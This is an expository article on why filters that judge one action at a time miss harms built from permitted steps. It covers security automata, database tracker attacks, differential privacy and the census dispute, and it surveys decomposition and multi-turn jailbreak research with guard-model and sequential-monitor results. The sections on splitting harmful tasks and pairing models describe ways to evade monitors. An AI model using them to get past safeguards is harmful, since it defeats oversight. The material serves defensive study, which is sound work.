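# Harms Built from Individually Permitted Actions, and Why Filters That Judge One Action at a Time Miss Them

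## What a filter that judges one action at a time can enforce

Many safety mechanisms for AI systems are *per-action filters*, which judge each action, request or message separately. When the system proposes to run a command, send a message or move an arm, the filter can allow or block the proposal, but it can't propose actions itself. Some harms get past these filters because they come from a combination of actions. For example, a program may have good reason to read a customer file and good reason to send an email, but doing one after the other may still leak data. Computer scientists worked out much of the theory of such failures before today's language models existed, while studying how to run untrusted programs.

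Per-action filters are used or proposed for several kinds of systems. Companies that offer language models run guard models, which classify a single prompt or reply as safe or unsafe. Coding agents (language models that run commands on a computer to carry out tasks) pause before a risky command until the user or a second model approves it. Robot controllers check each motor command against the positions of the robot and nearby objects, and block any command that would cause a collision. Proposed governors for autonomous weapons would check each strike against legal rules before the weapon is released.

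### Actions, traces and policies

An *action* is anything the filter judges, such as a shell command, a chat message, or a call to a payment service. A *trace* is the whole sequence of actions a system takes, and a *history* is the part of the trace before the action under review. A *policy* sorts traces into acceptable and unacceptable ones.

The *filter state* is all the information available to the filter when it decides. It always includes some description of the proposed action, and may also include a record of earlier actions or outside facts such as the time of day or the account name. Two situations with the same filter state get the same verdict. A filter can err by a miss, which lets a harmful action through, or by a *false block*, which refuses a legitimate one.

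### A filter with no memory

A filter whose decisions depend only on the proposed action is fully described by the set A of actions it allows. It passes a trace if and only if every action in the trace belongs to A. It therefore permits every sequence of actions from A, in any order and with any number of repeats.

Such a filter can't enforce rules that depend on the order or number of actions, as many ordinary rules do. A $100 cap on each payment doesn't limit how many payments are made, so fifty can go through. The filter also can't enforce "Get approval before emailing anyone outside the company", because approval followed by email contains the same two actions as email followed by approval. More generally, no memoryless filter can exactly enforce a policy that accepts each of two traces but rejects one run straight after the other. To pass both traces, the filter must have all their actions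 in A, so it also passes the combination.

The standard example comes from Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). Schneider, a computer scientist at Cornell University, had in mind systems that run code from elsewhere, as Java does. To stop that code from leaking what it finds, his rule forbids it from sending anything after it reads a file. The rule covers every file, and narrowing it to secret files changes which reads count but not the logic.

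A memoryless filter has three ways to handle the secret-file rule, all of them bad. It can leave secret reads out of A, and then a program that only wanted to check a local record cannot do its job. It can leave sending out of A, and then no program can send anything, whether or not it ever touched a secret. Or it can keep both in A, and then "read, send" passes, which is the leak. ("Send, read" passes as well, and should.)

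The first two options are at least safe. Schneider points out that ruling out additional executions never breaks a rule of this kind, so a stricter policy always enforces a looser one, even in the limit case where nothing may run. Shrinking A can therefore make any memoryless filter safe, but it causes false blocks.

This drawback is worse for some tasks than for others. *Sapien* (2026), which presents a policy engine for AI agents, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to refund "the person who sent me money last week". If the filter is a list of permitted tools, it must include at least two for the agent to finish the job, one that lists transactions and one that sends money. That list also lets the agent send any sum to anyone. Checking the recipient's name would help, but nobody can write the right name into the rule beforehand because the agent learns it only when it reads the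 transaction history.

### One bit of memory

Schneider's remedy is what he calls a security automaton, a small machine that runs alongside the program. For the file rule it needs two states. It starts in "no file read yet", where every action is allowed. A file read moves it permanently to "file read", and any other action leaves it where it is. In "file read", every action is allowed except sending. The automaton has no move for a send there, so it halts the program when the program tries one.

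A *stateful monitor* is a check that judges each new action using a record of earlier ones. This one is about the smallest possible, since it stores only one bit.

Schneider showed that a monitor that watches one run of a program and can only stop it, even with unlimited memory, can enforce only *safety properties*, which are rules that some particular bad thing never happens. The monitor has to judge each run by itself, without comparing it with runs that might have happened instead. It must reject a bad stretch even if later steps could correct it, because the program might stop first. And any run it rejects must have gone wrong after some finite number of steps. Access control meets these conditions. A strict ban on information flow (the movement of data from a source to a destination, directly or through intermediate steps) does not, because whether one value reveals another depends on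 what would have appeared in other runs. Monitors described as stopping leaks actually enforce a stricter rule.

A filter that judges one action at a time also cannot guarantee that something good will happen. In Schneider's example from electronic commerce, an automaton can bar a seller from doing anything except delivering once a customer has paid, but it cannot make the seller deliver, because the seller can simply stop. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) applies the same limit to language-model agents. A gate that prevents wrong bookings cannot force the agent to make the right one, so the remaining failures are omissions. Bauer, Ligatti and Walker's *More Enforceable Security Policies* studies monitors that can also suppress actions or insert new ones, but a filter that can only veto cannot insert the missing action. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider's *Computability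 Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* corrects parts of the original account of what monitors can enforce.

### Same state, same verdict

The file rule is an instance of a more general point. If an action *a* is harmless after history *h* but harmful after history *h′*, and both histories leave the filter in the same state when it judges *a*, then the filter errs in one of the two cases.

This follows because the verdict depends only on the filter state, so *a* gets the same verdict after *h* and *h′*. If the verdict is "allow", the filter misses the harm after *h′*, and if it is "block", the filter makes a false block after *h*.

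Randomizing the verdict does not help. A filter that allows *a* with probability *p* in that state misses the harm with probability *p* after *h′* and makes a false block with probability 1 − *p* after *h*, so the two error rates always add up to 1. The same is true of a language model acting as judge, however capable, if it receives the same input in both cases. Conversely, if no two histories clash in this way, every filter state has one correct verdict, and a filter that gives that verdict makes no errors.

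*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on monitoring coding agents, gives an example. A company keeps its server inventory in a sensitive file. The user allows the agent to read that file for local checks and to upload a harmless status report to an outside site. The agent uploads the report, then copies the inventory over it and runs exactly the same upload command again, which now sends out the inventory. A filter that judges only the text of the command must either block the harmless upload or permit the leak.

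Schneider's two-state automaton also gets this example wrong, but by blocking too much. Suppose that in one history the agent reads the inventory for a local check, and in the other it copies the inventory over the report. Copying involves reading, so both histories leave the automaton in its "file read" state, and it blocks the agent from uploading the report in either case. The upload would be harmful after the copy but harmless after the local check, which doesn't change the report. To distinguish the two cases, a monitor has to track where the data went, which is what information-flow tracking does.

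The argument does not establish how often the error happens. If harmful histories are rare, a filter that always allows *a* will be right nearly every time. That is somewhat reassuring about accidents but much less so about an adversary, who can choose the history deliberately. Rarity also makes blocking look worse. Sistla and colleagues note that because real attacks are rare in deployment, most of the actions a monitor blocks will be benign, even when its error rate is low.

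### Adding memory

The claim that a per-action filter cannot represent the rule applies only to a filter with a given state, and a designer can enlarge that state.

Pairing the automaton's current state with the proposed action turns the rule back into a per-action rule, but one that uses a larger state. Two states and three sorts of action (read, send, anything else) make six pairs. The filter blocks one of them, "file read, send", and allows the other five. The same construction works for any rule that needs only finite memory. An automaton with *m* states and *k* sorts of action gives *m* × *k* pairs, each marked allow or block.

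A few rules do need memory that grows without limit. Schneider's example is the requirement that some variable always equal the sum of all its earlier values. He thought such cases hardly mattered in practice, because the security policies that real systems enforced needed only modest storage. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) makes a similar claim about office agents. It is a conceptual paper without experiments, written partly from a company called Kyvvu. A system can check three of its eight sample policies before the task starts, including one that requires the agent to have a registered owner and purpose. The other five depend on the path so far, so ordinary access control, which ignores the path, cannot express them. But the system doesn't have to reread the whole history at each step to enforce these five. It can keep a short running record of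 the most sensitive data the agent has touched, whether a human has approved, and the number of steps taken. A policy that keeps two agents on opposite sides of an information barrier also needs a record that the agents share.

So knowing that a filter judges one action at a time reveals little about what it can enforce. When one fails, it is more useful to ask which fact its state lacked, and whether anyone could have supplied that fact before the filter had to decide.

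### Automata for conversations

Recent papers build on Schneider's construction. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) builds monitor automata inside the operating-system kernel from rules about time, including rules that one event must follow another within a deadline. *SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to conversations with a language model. It targets multi-turn jailbreaks, which are attempts to get forbidden help from a model over several messages, each of which may look harmless on its own.

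SpecGuard reduces each turn of a dialogue to yes-or-no facts from a fixed list of fifteen, such as "the user asks to continue", "the reply contains procedural detail" and "the reply is an effective refusal". Ten rules, written in linear temporal logic, describe forbidden patterns. This notation can express what holds now, at the next step, or at some point in a sequence. A program compiles each rule into an automaton.

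Four of the rules describe a single turn, and their automata have two states, "still looking" and "violation found". The other six span two consecutive turns, so their automata need a third state to record that the previous turn contained the first half of the pattern. One of these six covers a user who states a harmful aim, asks the model to carry on in the next turn, and gets a reply with usable detail. In live use, the system releases each reply only after it has advanced all ten automata and none has reached "violation found".

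Li and colleagues compared SpecGuard with four open guard models on 10,075 dialogues from three benchmark sets. The guard models judged each turn separately and raised an alarm if any turn looked bad. Li and colleagues also ran the four same-turn rules without the six cross-turn ones, on the same facts. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of violations caught with the share of alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

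| Benchmark | Best guard model, turn by turn | Four same-turn rules | All ten rules | Extra violations caught by the cross-turn rules | Extra false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDialBench, Chinese | 0.759 | 0.975 | 0.981 | 25 | 1 |
| SafeDialBench, English | 0.652 | 0.899 | 0.942 | 172 | 14 |
| SafeMTData | 0.717 | 0.877 | 0.939 | 184 | 5 |

The cross-turn rules clearly help, though they slightly increase false alarms. SpecGuard has most of its lead over the guard models even without them, so memory of the previous turn explains only part of that lead. It is hard to tell from these numbers how much memory contributes overall, because the same-turn rules also use some memory. Some of the fifteen facts summarise the dialogue so far, such as whether an earlier turn set up the aim that the user now refers to.

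Li and colleagues also prove that each automaton accepts exactly the sequences its rule describes. But several dozen hand-written text matchers first convert the text into a list of facts, and no proof covers that step. If the matchers turn two replies into the same facts, the automata treat them alike, even if the replies differ in what they would let someone do. With all ten rules running, SpecGuard raised a false alarm on 10.7% of the harmless English dialogues in SafeDialBench.

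### What a state can lack

Three kinds of information go missing from filter states, and each calls for a different repair.

*Earlier actions* are the most familiar. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a guardrail for agents that handle orders and refunds, and lists what a verdict may depend on besides the proposed call: the records in the company's system, earlier actions, what the user has been shown, a prior authorization, and whether the agent has already tried the same operation. Most of this information is logged. According to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the defences that ship with such agents are still mostly rules about single calls or single prompts. Within one program, fixing this is an engineering job of the kind Schneider described. It is harder when the earlier actions happened somewhere the filter can't access.

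A *channel* is any route by which an action affects the world or passes information, whether or not the filter tracks it. Memory doesn't help with an untracked channel, because nothing that passes through it is recorded. Schneider warned about this in the paper that introduced the two-state automaton. The automaton enforces the informal rule only if its definition of "send" covers every way of sending, and there may be many, "some obvious and others buried deep within the bowels of the target". Sistla and colleagues' more recent monitor has the same problem. It follows files and network requests closely, but it does not model what happens inside databases or in processes that keep running in the background after a command has finished. It can block those channels outright, but then, like a memoryless filter, it also blocks harmless actions.

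*Purpose and downstream use* are the hardest to supply. Downstream use is what a person or system does with an output after its release. A related concept is *semantic harm*, which depends on what an output means or does rather than on its form. Sistla and colleagues set aside some attacks as purely semantic, such as a malicious change to code in a file that the agent has permission to edit. Every read, write and network request in such an attack can be permitted. They suggest pairing the monitor with a language-model classifier to catch these attacks, but any guarantee then holds only when the classifier is right. Some writers also cite Rice's theorem, a result on the limits of computation, to argue against any general test for harmful meaning.

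Downstream use also comes after the filter's verdict, and a monitor in Schneider's sense has no information about future steps. A designer can add a proxy for that use to the filter state, such as a declared purpose or a verified profession, which separates some users from others. But an honest user and a dishonest one can make the same declaration and send the same request, and the filter is then in the same state for both.

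## Statistical databases: permitted queries that reveal a private fact

The operator of a statistical database lets users ask for counts, totals and averages over groups of people, but refuses any question about one person. Census offices, hospitals and employers all run such databases. By the 1970s computer scientists knew that a series of permitted answers could reveal the private facts about individuals that the operator meant to hide.

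Suppose a company's payroll database refuses every query about fewer than ten people. A user asks for the total salary of the 20 people in the accounts department and gets $1,240,000. The user then asks for the total for the 19 people in accounts other than the department head and gets $1,178,000. The difference, $62,000, is the department head's salary. Both groups are well above the minimum size, and neither total reveals anyone's pay by itself.

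Passwords and access rights don't help, because the user is entitled to both answers. In *Data Security*, Denning and Denning therefore treat "inference control", which guards against carefully chosen series of queries, as separate from access control.

### Minimum group size and the tracker

A minimum group size is a per-action filter that keeps no record of earlier queries, so it treats the 19-person query the same whether or not the user already has the total for 20. It also needs a matching maximum, since a user could otherwise subtract the total for "everyone but the head of accounts" from the total for "everyone". A database with *n* records and a minimum of *k* therefore answers only queries that cover between *k* and *n* − *k* people.

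Denning, Denning and Schwartz's *The Tracker* (1979) showed that this rule almost never protects anyone. Its example is a college with twelve employees and *k* = 2, so a query must cover between two and ten people. A user knows that Dodd is the only female professor of computer science and wants her salary. The database refuses a direct query because it covers only one person. But it will report that the five women together earn $90,000 and that the four women who aren't computer science professors earn $75,000, so the user can work out that Dodd earns $15,000.

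That trick, which builds on earlier work by Jan Schlörer, needs a new pair of groups for each target. Denning and colleagues found a *general tracker*, a single group that works against everybody. Any group with between 2*k* and *n* − 2*k* members will do. In the college, the seven men qualify, and the user asks for four totals:

| Group | Total salary |
|---|---|
| Men | $104,000 |
| Women | $90,000 |
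| Men, plus any female computer science professor | $119,000 |
| Women, plus any female computer science professor | $90,000 |

The totals for men and for women add up to the whole payroll, $194,000. The two padded groups together count every employee once and Dodd twice, which makes $209,000. The difference is again $15,000. The general formula, for a forbidden small group *C* and a tracker *T*, is

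total(*C*) = total(*C* or *T*) + total(*C* or not *T*) − total(*T*) − total(not *T*).

The database answers all four queries on the right. The tracker and its complement each have between 2*k* and *n* − 2*k* members, so adding fewer than *k* people to either keeps it within the permitted range.

Raising *k* doesn't make the rule secure. General trackers can exist until *k* reaches a quarter of the database, and a method that uses two groups at once works up to a third. With *k* that high, the database refuses every query about less than a third of its records and is nearly useless for statistics. Even then, Denning and colleagues could usually find a combination of queries that isolated a given person. Trackers are also more common in more detailed data. One is certain to exist if *n* is at least 4*k* and the records fall into at least 2*k* + 1 distinguishable classes. Schlörer found that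 ten characteristics were enough to tell apart 98% of the records in a medical database.

### Limits on overlap

The payroll attack used two groups with 19 members in common, so an obvious fix is to refuse any query that overlaps too much with an earlier one. To do this, the database must keep a record of past queries. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton's *Secure Databases* (1979) criticised the access controls of its day for keeping no history of the information they had already given out.

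An overlap limit increases the number of queries the attack needs. Suppose every query covers *k* people and no two queries share more than *r*. To isolate one salary, the user has to cancel out the salaries of the other *k* − 1 people in some query, and each further query can cancel at most *r* of them. The attack therefore takes at least 1 + (*k* − 1)/*r* queries. With groups of 20 and an overlap of at most one person, it takes at least 20 queries instead of the two that are enough without the limit.

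But a patient user can still work out what one person earns. With three people, A, B and C, the user can ask for the total earnings of each pair. Any two of these queries share only one person. If the totals are $90,000 for A and B, $100,000 for A and C, and $110,000 for B and C, then A earns half of (90,000 + 100,000 − 110,000), or $40,000. The same algebra works for larger groups but needs more queries.

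The limit also blocks ordinary research, such as comparing women's average pay with the average for all staff, because every woman is in both groups.

### Auditing the whole history

A more thorough stateful monitor keeps a record of every query it has answered. Before answering a new one, it checks whether all the answers together would reveal anyone's exact value. For totals, it can do this with linear algebra, treating each answer as an equation in the unknown salaries and checking whether the equations determine any individual salary. With *n* records, this takes on the order of *n*² steps per query, or about ten billion for a database of 100,000 people.

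Yes-or-no data are harder to audit because the auditor must also consider that every value is 0 or 1. If all 30 people in a group have a disease, one count of the cases exposes all of them. The general problem is coNP-hard, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case.

A refusal can also reveal a private fact. Suppose a user asks for the highest salary among A, B and C and learns that it is $90,000. The user then asks for the highest salary among A and B. If that is also $90,000, the auditor can safely answer, because C could earn anything up to that amount. If it is lower, the answer would show that C earns the $90,000, so the auditor refuses. But a user who knows how the auditor works can infer C's salary from the refusal.

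The auditor can close this gap by deciding without looking at the data and refusing a query whenever any possible answer would expose someone. Refusals then reveal nothing, but the auditor must refuse the query about A and B even when the true answer is harmless, which is a false block.

Even with a complete record of its past answers, an auditor that guards only against exact disclosure will still let a user narrow a salary down to within a dollar. The record also leaves out anything the user learned elsewhere. A user who already knows 19 of the 20 salaries in accounts, or who pools answers with a colleague, can learn the last one from a single permitted total.

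### How much error is enough

Denning and colleagues concluded that a database cannot maintain complete secrecy while providing exact statistics for arbitrary groups, and that designers had to give up one or the other. One option they listed was adding random errors to the data or the answers, which left open how large the errors had to be.

*Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* (Dinur and Nissim, 2003) gave a lower limit on the error needed to protect privacy. In its model, the database holds one private bit per person, and a query returns the number of 1s in a chosen group, with an error of at most *E*. An attacker with unlimited time can query every possible group and then find a string of bits that fits all the answers to within *E*. Any such string is wrong about at most 4*E* people.

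The proof starts with the people who have a 1 but are marked 0 in the attacker's string. The database answered a query about exactly this group. The true count and the attacker's count are both within *E* of that answer, so they differ by at most 2*E*. The true count is the size of the group and the attacker's count is zero, so the group has at most 2*E* members. By the same argument, at most 2*E* people have a 0 but are marked 1, so the attacker is wrong about at most 4*E* people in total. With 1,000 people and errors of up to 25, the attacker gets at least 900 right.

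Asking about every group would take 2ⁿ queries, which is impossible for any real database. Dinur and Nissim also describe a more practical attack, which uses roughly *n* log² *n* random queries and linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to recover nearly the whole database if the errors are much smaller than √*n*. The attack works however the operator generates the errors. For a million people, √*n* is 1,000, so counts that are off by a handful give no protection against someone who can ask enough questions. Dwork and Roth's textbook, cited in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, generalises this into a "Fundamental Law of Information Recovery": a database that answers too many questions too precisely always exposes the people in it.

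### Differential privacy

Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith proposed *differential privacy* in 2006. In *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*, Dwork writes that the problem differential privacy addresses remains even when the operator fully controls who can access the data, where the data flow and what people use them for.

The definition concerns the randomized procedure *M* that produces the answers. Take any two databases *D* and *D′* that differ in one person's record, and any set *S* of possible outputs. Then *M* is ε-differentially private if

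Pr[*M*(*D*) is in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) is in *S*].

Under differential privacy, changing one person's record can't make any outcome more than e^ε times as likely, where ε (epsilon) measures the privacy loss. An observer who knows every other record might think it equally likely that the last person does or doesn't have a certain disease. After one answer with ε = 0.1, the observer's confidence in either possibility can rise from 50% to at most 52.5%. The limit is 73% with ε = 1 and over 99% with ε = 5.

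The usual way to meet the definition is to add random noise in proportion to the most one person's record can change the answer. One record changes a count by at most 1, so Laplace noise with an average size of 1/ε is enough. Salary totals need much more noise. If the database caps salaries at $200,000 and answers each query with ε = 0.5, the average size of the noise is $400,000 per answer. Subtracting the total for 19 people from the total for 20 then reveals almost nothing about the head of accounts. The noise also makes both totals useless, but in a total for 20,000 people it would average only $20 per person.

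Losses add across queries. If two answers carry independent noise, the probability of seeing both is the product of their separate probabilities, so the factors multiply: e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁ + ε₂). The sum still holds if the user chooses the second query after seeing the first answer. An operator can therefore set a total budget and subtract from it with each answer. Suppose the budget is ε = 1 and users want counts:

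| Counts released | ε for each | Average error in each count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 100 |

An error of 100 hardly matters for a city of 500,000 but makes the figure for a village of 80 useless. The operator can also divide the budget unevenly, for example by giving half to one main count, with an average error of 2, and spreading the rest over 50 others. If the operator accepts a tiny chance of exceeding the bound, more refined accounting lets the total loss grow more slowly than the plain sum.

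The database stops answering queries once the budget runs out. When this happens depends on how many queries it has received, not on what the records contain, so the refusal reveals nothing about anyone.

In the terms of the previous section, this is a stateful monitor whose memory is a single number. One number is enough because the harm from each query can be measured and added to a running total. The operator doesn't have to spot a suspicious combination of queries, guess what the user already knows, or decide whether the user is a researcher or a snoop. A query uses the same amount of the budget whether or not the user is honest. But mathematics doesn't determine how large the budget should be.

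### The price in accuracy: the US census

Federal law requires the US Census Bureau to keep people anonymous in the statistics it publishes. For the 2020 census the bureau adopted a system based on differential privacy. Officials argued that faster computers, voter lists and commercial data had made it easier to re-identify people, according to Montana Public Radio's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026). The bureau added noise to the detailed figures that states use to draw voting districts, but not to the state totals that determine seats in Congress.

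Early tests alarmed many users of those figures, and Republican officials in Alabama sued to block the method. The case was dropped, and states drew their maps from the noisy data. By then the bureau had settled on a large budget, ε = 17.14 for the redistricting data on people. The formal guarantee at that budget allows the odds between two versions of a person's record to shift by a factor of about 28 million, so it was weak even though the noise was controversial.

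In June 2026 the Department of Commerce, the bureau's parent department, prohibited the method. Its *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) bans "noise infusion" in all new products of the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The agencies must instead make their figures less precise, by rounding or merging categories, or withhold them as a last resort. The ban also covers older techniques such as swapping records between places (Census Bureau, *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*, 2026), but it does not change the published 2020 results.

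The order gave no reason for the change, according to the North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management (2026), but bureau officials have argued publicly that noise erodes trust because advanced methods are hard to explain. Lost trust is a real drawback, and the mathematics of privacy doesn't account for it. But John Abowd, who led the 2020 system as the bureau's chief scientist, told NPR, in an article carried by Montana Public Radio, that most mapmakers would probably find coarsened redistricting data unusable. Desfontaines, in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, objects that banning a tool does not remove the trade-off behind it.

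Dinur and Nissim's result supports Desfontaines on this point because it holds however the errors arise, including from rounding. If the errors must stay small, the remaining protection is to publish fewer figures. But their theorem concerns queries about arbitrary groups, while the bureau chooses its tables in advance and can check them together, so the theorem doesn't establish how many figures the bureau must cut.

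The ban has already caused delays. The bureau published the first 2025 results of the American Community Survey, its large annual household survey, six weeks late. In November 2026, its calendar listed the next batch, normally due in December, as "TBD", according to Talking Points Memo's *A Critical Census Bureau Survey Is in Limbo*. The bureau plans to release a trial product for the 2030 census in mid-2027. A later administration could revoke the order before that census.

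### Measuring what a language model's answers teach

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, apply the same approach to language models. They study *decomposition*, in which a user splits a task that would be refused into subtasks that are each acceptable alone. The user may then piece together the forbidden answer from the replies, just as the payroll user pieced together a salary. So they measure how much a user learns from a set of replies, while most safety tests check whether any single reply broke a rule.

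Take a harmful question with one correct answer. Let *p* be the probability that the adversary gives to that answer before talking to the model, and *p′* the probability afterwards. The leakage is

*p′* × log(*p′*/*p*).

The logarithm alone would treat a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 the same as a rise from 0.001 to 0.009, since both are ninefold. Multiplying by *p′* gives about 1.98 for the first and 0.02 for the second (with natural logarithms), which reflects that an adversary at 0.009 still knows very little. If a question has several harmful answers, the total leakage is the sum of their leakages, and growing confidence in a harmless answer doesn't count.

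Glukhov and colleagues tested this on 99 multiple-choice biology and chemistry questions from a benchmark used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. A guard model flagged every question when it was asked directly. Two small language models then each acted as the adversary against a larger one, while the guard model checked both prompts and replies. In biology, with one of the small models, average leakage was 0.95 for decomposition and 0.43 for a standard jailbreak method. Decomposition also triggered fewer flags per attempt, 0.34 compared with 1.15. In chemistry, with the same small model, leakage was 0.48 compared with 0.32, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

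The proposed defence limits the expected leakage of each reply to some ε. Total leakage over *k* questions is then at most *k*ε plus a term for how far the replies depend on one another. That term is zero if the replies are independent given the adversary's starting beliefs. This restores the budget, and the mechanism that enforces it needs no memory of earlier questions.

The mechanism is crude. It returns the model's reply with probability *t* and otherwise returns something uninformative, such as a blank. The provider sets *t* by dividing ε by the most that any single reply could leak, capping the result at 1. Suppose the worst reply leaks 2, and the provider will accept a total leak of 1 over ten questions. Then ε is 0.1 per reply and *t* is 0.05, so users get a real reply one time in twenty. If blanks are worthless, honest users lose 95% of the model's usefulness wherever the mechanism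 applies.

A cleverer mechanism could do better, but Glukhov and colleagues prove a limit that applies to every mechanism. An honest user can learn at most ε from a reply, plus whatever uncertainty about the user's question would remain if the answer to the harmful question were known, plus the amount the reply teaches an adversary about harmless answers. If the honest user and the adversary want the same fact, that uncertainty is zero. A toxicologist whose question a poisoner might also ask therefore gains little from a cleverer design.

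These guarantees also depend on what the provider assumes about the adversary. The bound covers only a chosen set of *priors*, the beliefs an adversary might start with. Someone whose beliefs fall outside that set, perhaps because they already know all but one step of a procedure, could learn much more from a single reply than the provider allowed for. Differential privacy needs no such assumption, because its inequality holds whatever the observer already knows. The provider must also list the harmful questions and their harmful answers in advance, and work out the most that any reply could reveal about them. A payroll office can calculate how much one salary changes a total, but for language models, Glukhov and colleagues measured leakage only on multiple-choice questions, with two small models standing in for the adversary, and they did not test the defence.

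## A harmful task split into harmless requests in one conversation

Decomposition also works for tasks larger than answering a multiple-choice question, such as writing malware or running a phishing campaign. If all the subtasks arrive in one conversation, a monitor that keeps track of earlier requests can at least assess them together.

### Mosaic prompts

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) described the problem early and called it "mosaic prompts". Malware, for example, is made of functions that ordinary programs also contain. A user who knows how the functions fit together can ask for each one in a separate conversation and then assemble them. The filter may judge every function correctly, but it never receives the plan or the other functions, so it can't distinguish this user from an ordinary programmer.

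The user must know which pieces to ask for and how to join them, which can be most of the work. Any model will print single letters, which could spell out any forbidden text, but a user who knows which letters to request already has the text. The danger therefore depends on how much the user must already know, though the model may sometimes supply the plan too. The same paper contains formal theorems about judging meaning, but the mosaic argument doesn't depend on them. A footnote credits Isaac Asimov with a very similar idea. In one of his novels, several robots each do something that looks innocent to them, and together they poison a person.

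Banning users who repeatedly trigger the filter wouldn't help much. In the multiple-choice tests from the previous section, Glukhov and colleagues found that one of the two small models playing the adversary triggered the guard model only 0.03 times per biology question, over about six exchanges.

### A strong model and a weak one

With mosaic prompts, the user joins the pieces. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) studied adversaries who use a second model to do this. They paired a strong model that refuses harmful requests with a weak one that seldom refuses but often lacks the skill to complete them. Many harmful tasks combine a difficult but harmless part with an easy, harmful one, so the strong model can do the difficult part and the weak model can do the rest. A person chose how to split some tasks, and the weak model proposed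 the split for others.

To check that pairing models mattered, and not just splitting the task, Jones and colleagues also tested single models on the whole task and, where possible, on all of its parts. The table shows the better of the two results for each model.

| Task | Weak model alone | Strong model alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code with a deliberate security flaw (Llama 2 70B, Claude 3 Opus) | 3% | 0% | 43% |
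| The same task (Mistral 7B, Claude 3 Opus) | 24% | 0% | 50% |
| Hacking scripts (Mixtral 8x7B, Claude 3 Opus) | 11% | 2% | 22% |
| Explicit images in unrealistic settings (Stable Diffusion 1.5, DALL-E 3) | 2% | 0% | 30% |

The gain is largest when the weak model can do almost nothing by itself. Mistral 7B alone already succeeded about a quarter of the time, so adding the strong model only doubled its success rate.

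These models are now old. Claude 3 Opus wrote the tasks, and another language model, GPT-4, graded the code. Jones and colleagues made little effort to jailbreak the strong models, so the figures don't show that pairing works better than a good jailbreak. But the strong model's part in each success was harmless, so a perfect filter on its outputs would have let all of them through.

### Reading the requests together

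*Sequentially contextual harm* is harm that shows only when several instructions or actions are read together. The term comes from a 2025 workshop paper, *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm*, which tested whether off-the-shelf language models could infer a user's intent from a list of subtasks. On its 50 agent tasks, splitting tasks into subtasks reduced GPT-4o's refusal rate from 50% to 10%. The best monitor correctly classified 86% of cases as malicious or benign.

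That result was fragile. The monitors did much worse when a goal was split into subtasks than when it was stated openly, and their accuracy fell drastically when the list also included unrelated harmless tasks. Neither better prompts nor combining several monitors reliably helped, and more capable models weren't consistently better monitors.

Yueh-Han Chen, Nitish Joshi and colleagues reported better results in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2025). Their sequential monitor is a language model, separate from the one doing the work, and it runs each time the user makes a request:

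1. The monitor receives all the user's requests so far, including the new one, but not the replies.
2. It estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that the requests together serve a malicious goal. In one version it first lists up to five guesses about the goal, gives each a probability of harm, and uses the highest.
3. If the estimate reaches a set threshold, the system stops the exchange. Otherwise the request goes through, and the monitor rereads the longer list when the next one arrives.

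Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and the estimates after each of four requests are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. The system stops at the fourth request, even though that request might have scored 0.1 in a new conversation. The filter's state is the list of requests, which grows with every turn.

Chen and colleagues tested the idea on DecomposedHarm, their dataset of 4,634 tasks, and reported a defence success rate of 93%. They also found that cheap models worked well as monitors. They counted an alarm as a success if it came at or before the request that makes the harmful goal achievable, so a very early alarm scores the same as a well-timed one.

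### How much the memory contributes

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, turned 582 harmful and 583 benign agent tasks from DecomposedHarm into full conversations. The harmful tasks have between three and thirteen requests each, with a median of seven. The researchers had the language model Gemma 4 write the agent's messages and invent the results of its actions. They then compared monitors at settings that flagged at most 10% of the benign conversations.

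The table also gives the results with Gemma 4 as the monitor. "Well-timed" means the first alarm came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the goal. The two percentages in each row can come from different thresholds.

| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Attacks flagged | Well-timed alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | The agent's action | 78% | 33% |
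| The whole conversation so far | The agent's current action | 94% | 43% |
| The whole conversation so far | The intent of all the tasks together | 96% | 17% |
| Requests and tool results so far (Chen and colleagues' simplest prompt) | The probability of a harmful goal | 94% | 14% |

The first two monitors both judge the agent's current action, and the main difference is that the second can read what came before. The second misses 6% of attacks, compared with 22% for the first.

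The 78% is more surprising, because if every piece of an attack were harmless by itself, a monitor without memory should flag attacks no more often than benign conversations, at most 10% of the time here. GPT-5.6 Luna caught 90% of attacks without memory and only slightly more, 96%, with it. Many of these attacks evidently contain a step that looks bad by itself. Pramod and colleagues found that the agent often did something concretely harmful several requests before the one that completed the goal.

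The agent's messages may also help the monitor, because the agent has read the whole conversation and its current message can include information from earlier turns. Gemma 4 was also told the attacker's real goal when it wrote those messages. To check whether this mattered, Pramod and colleagues regenerated 50 attacks without revealing the goal, and the monitor that judges overall intent flagged 40, compared with 42 before. But in 34 of those 40, the monitor first raised an alarm on a user request, and the user's requests were identical in both versions. The check therefore provides little evidence about hints in the agent's messages, which are all that the monitor without memory reads.

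### Early alarms and easy comparisons

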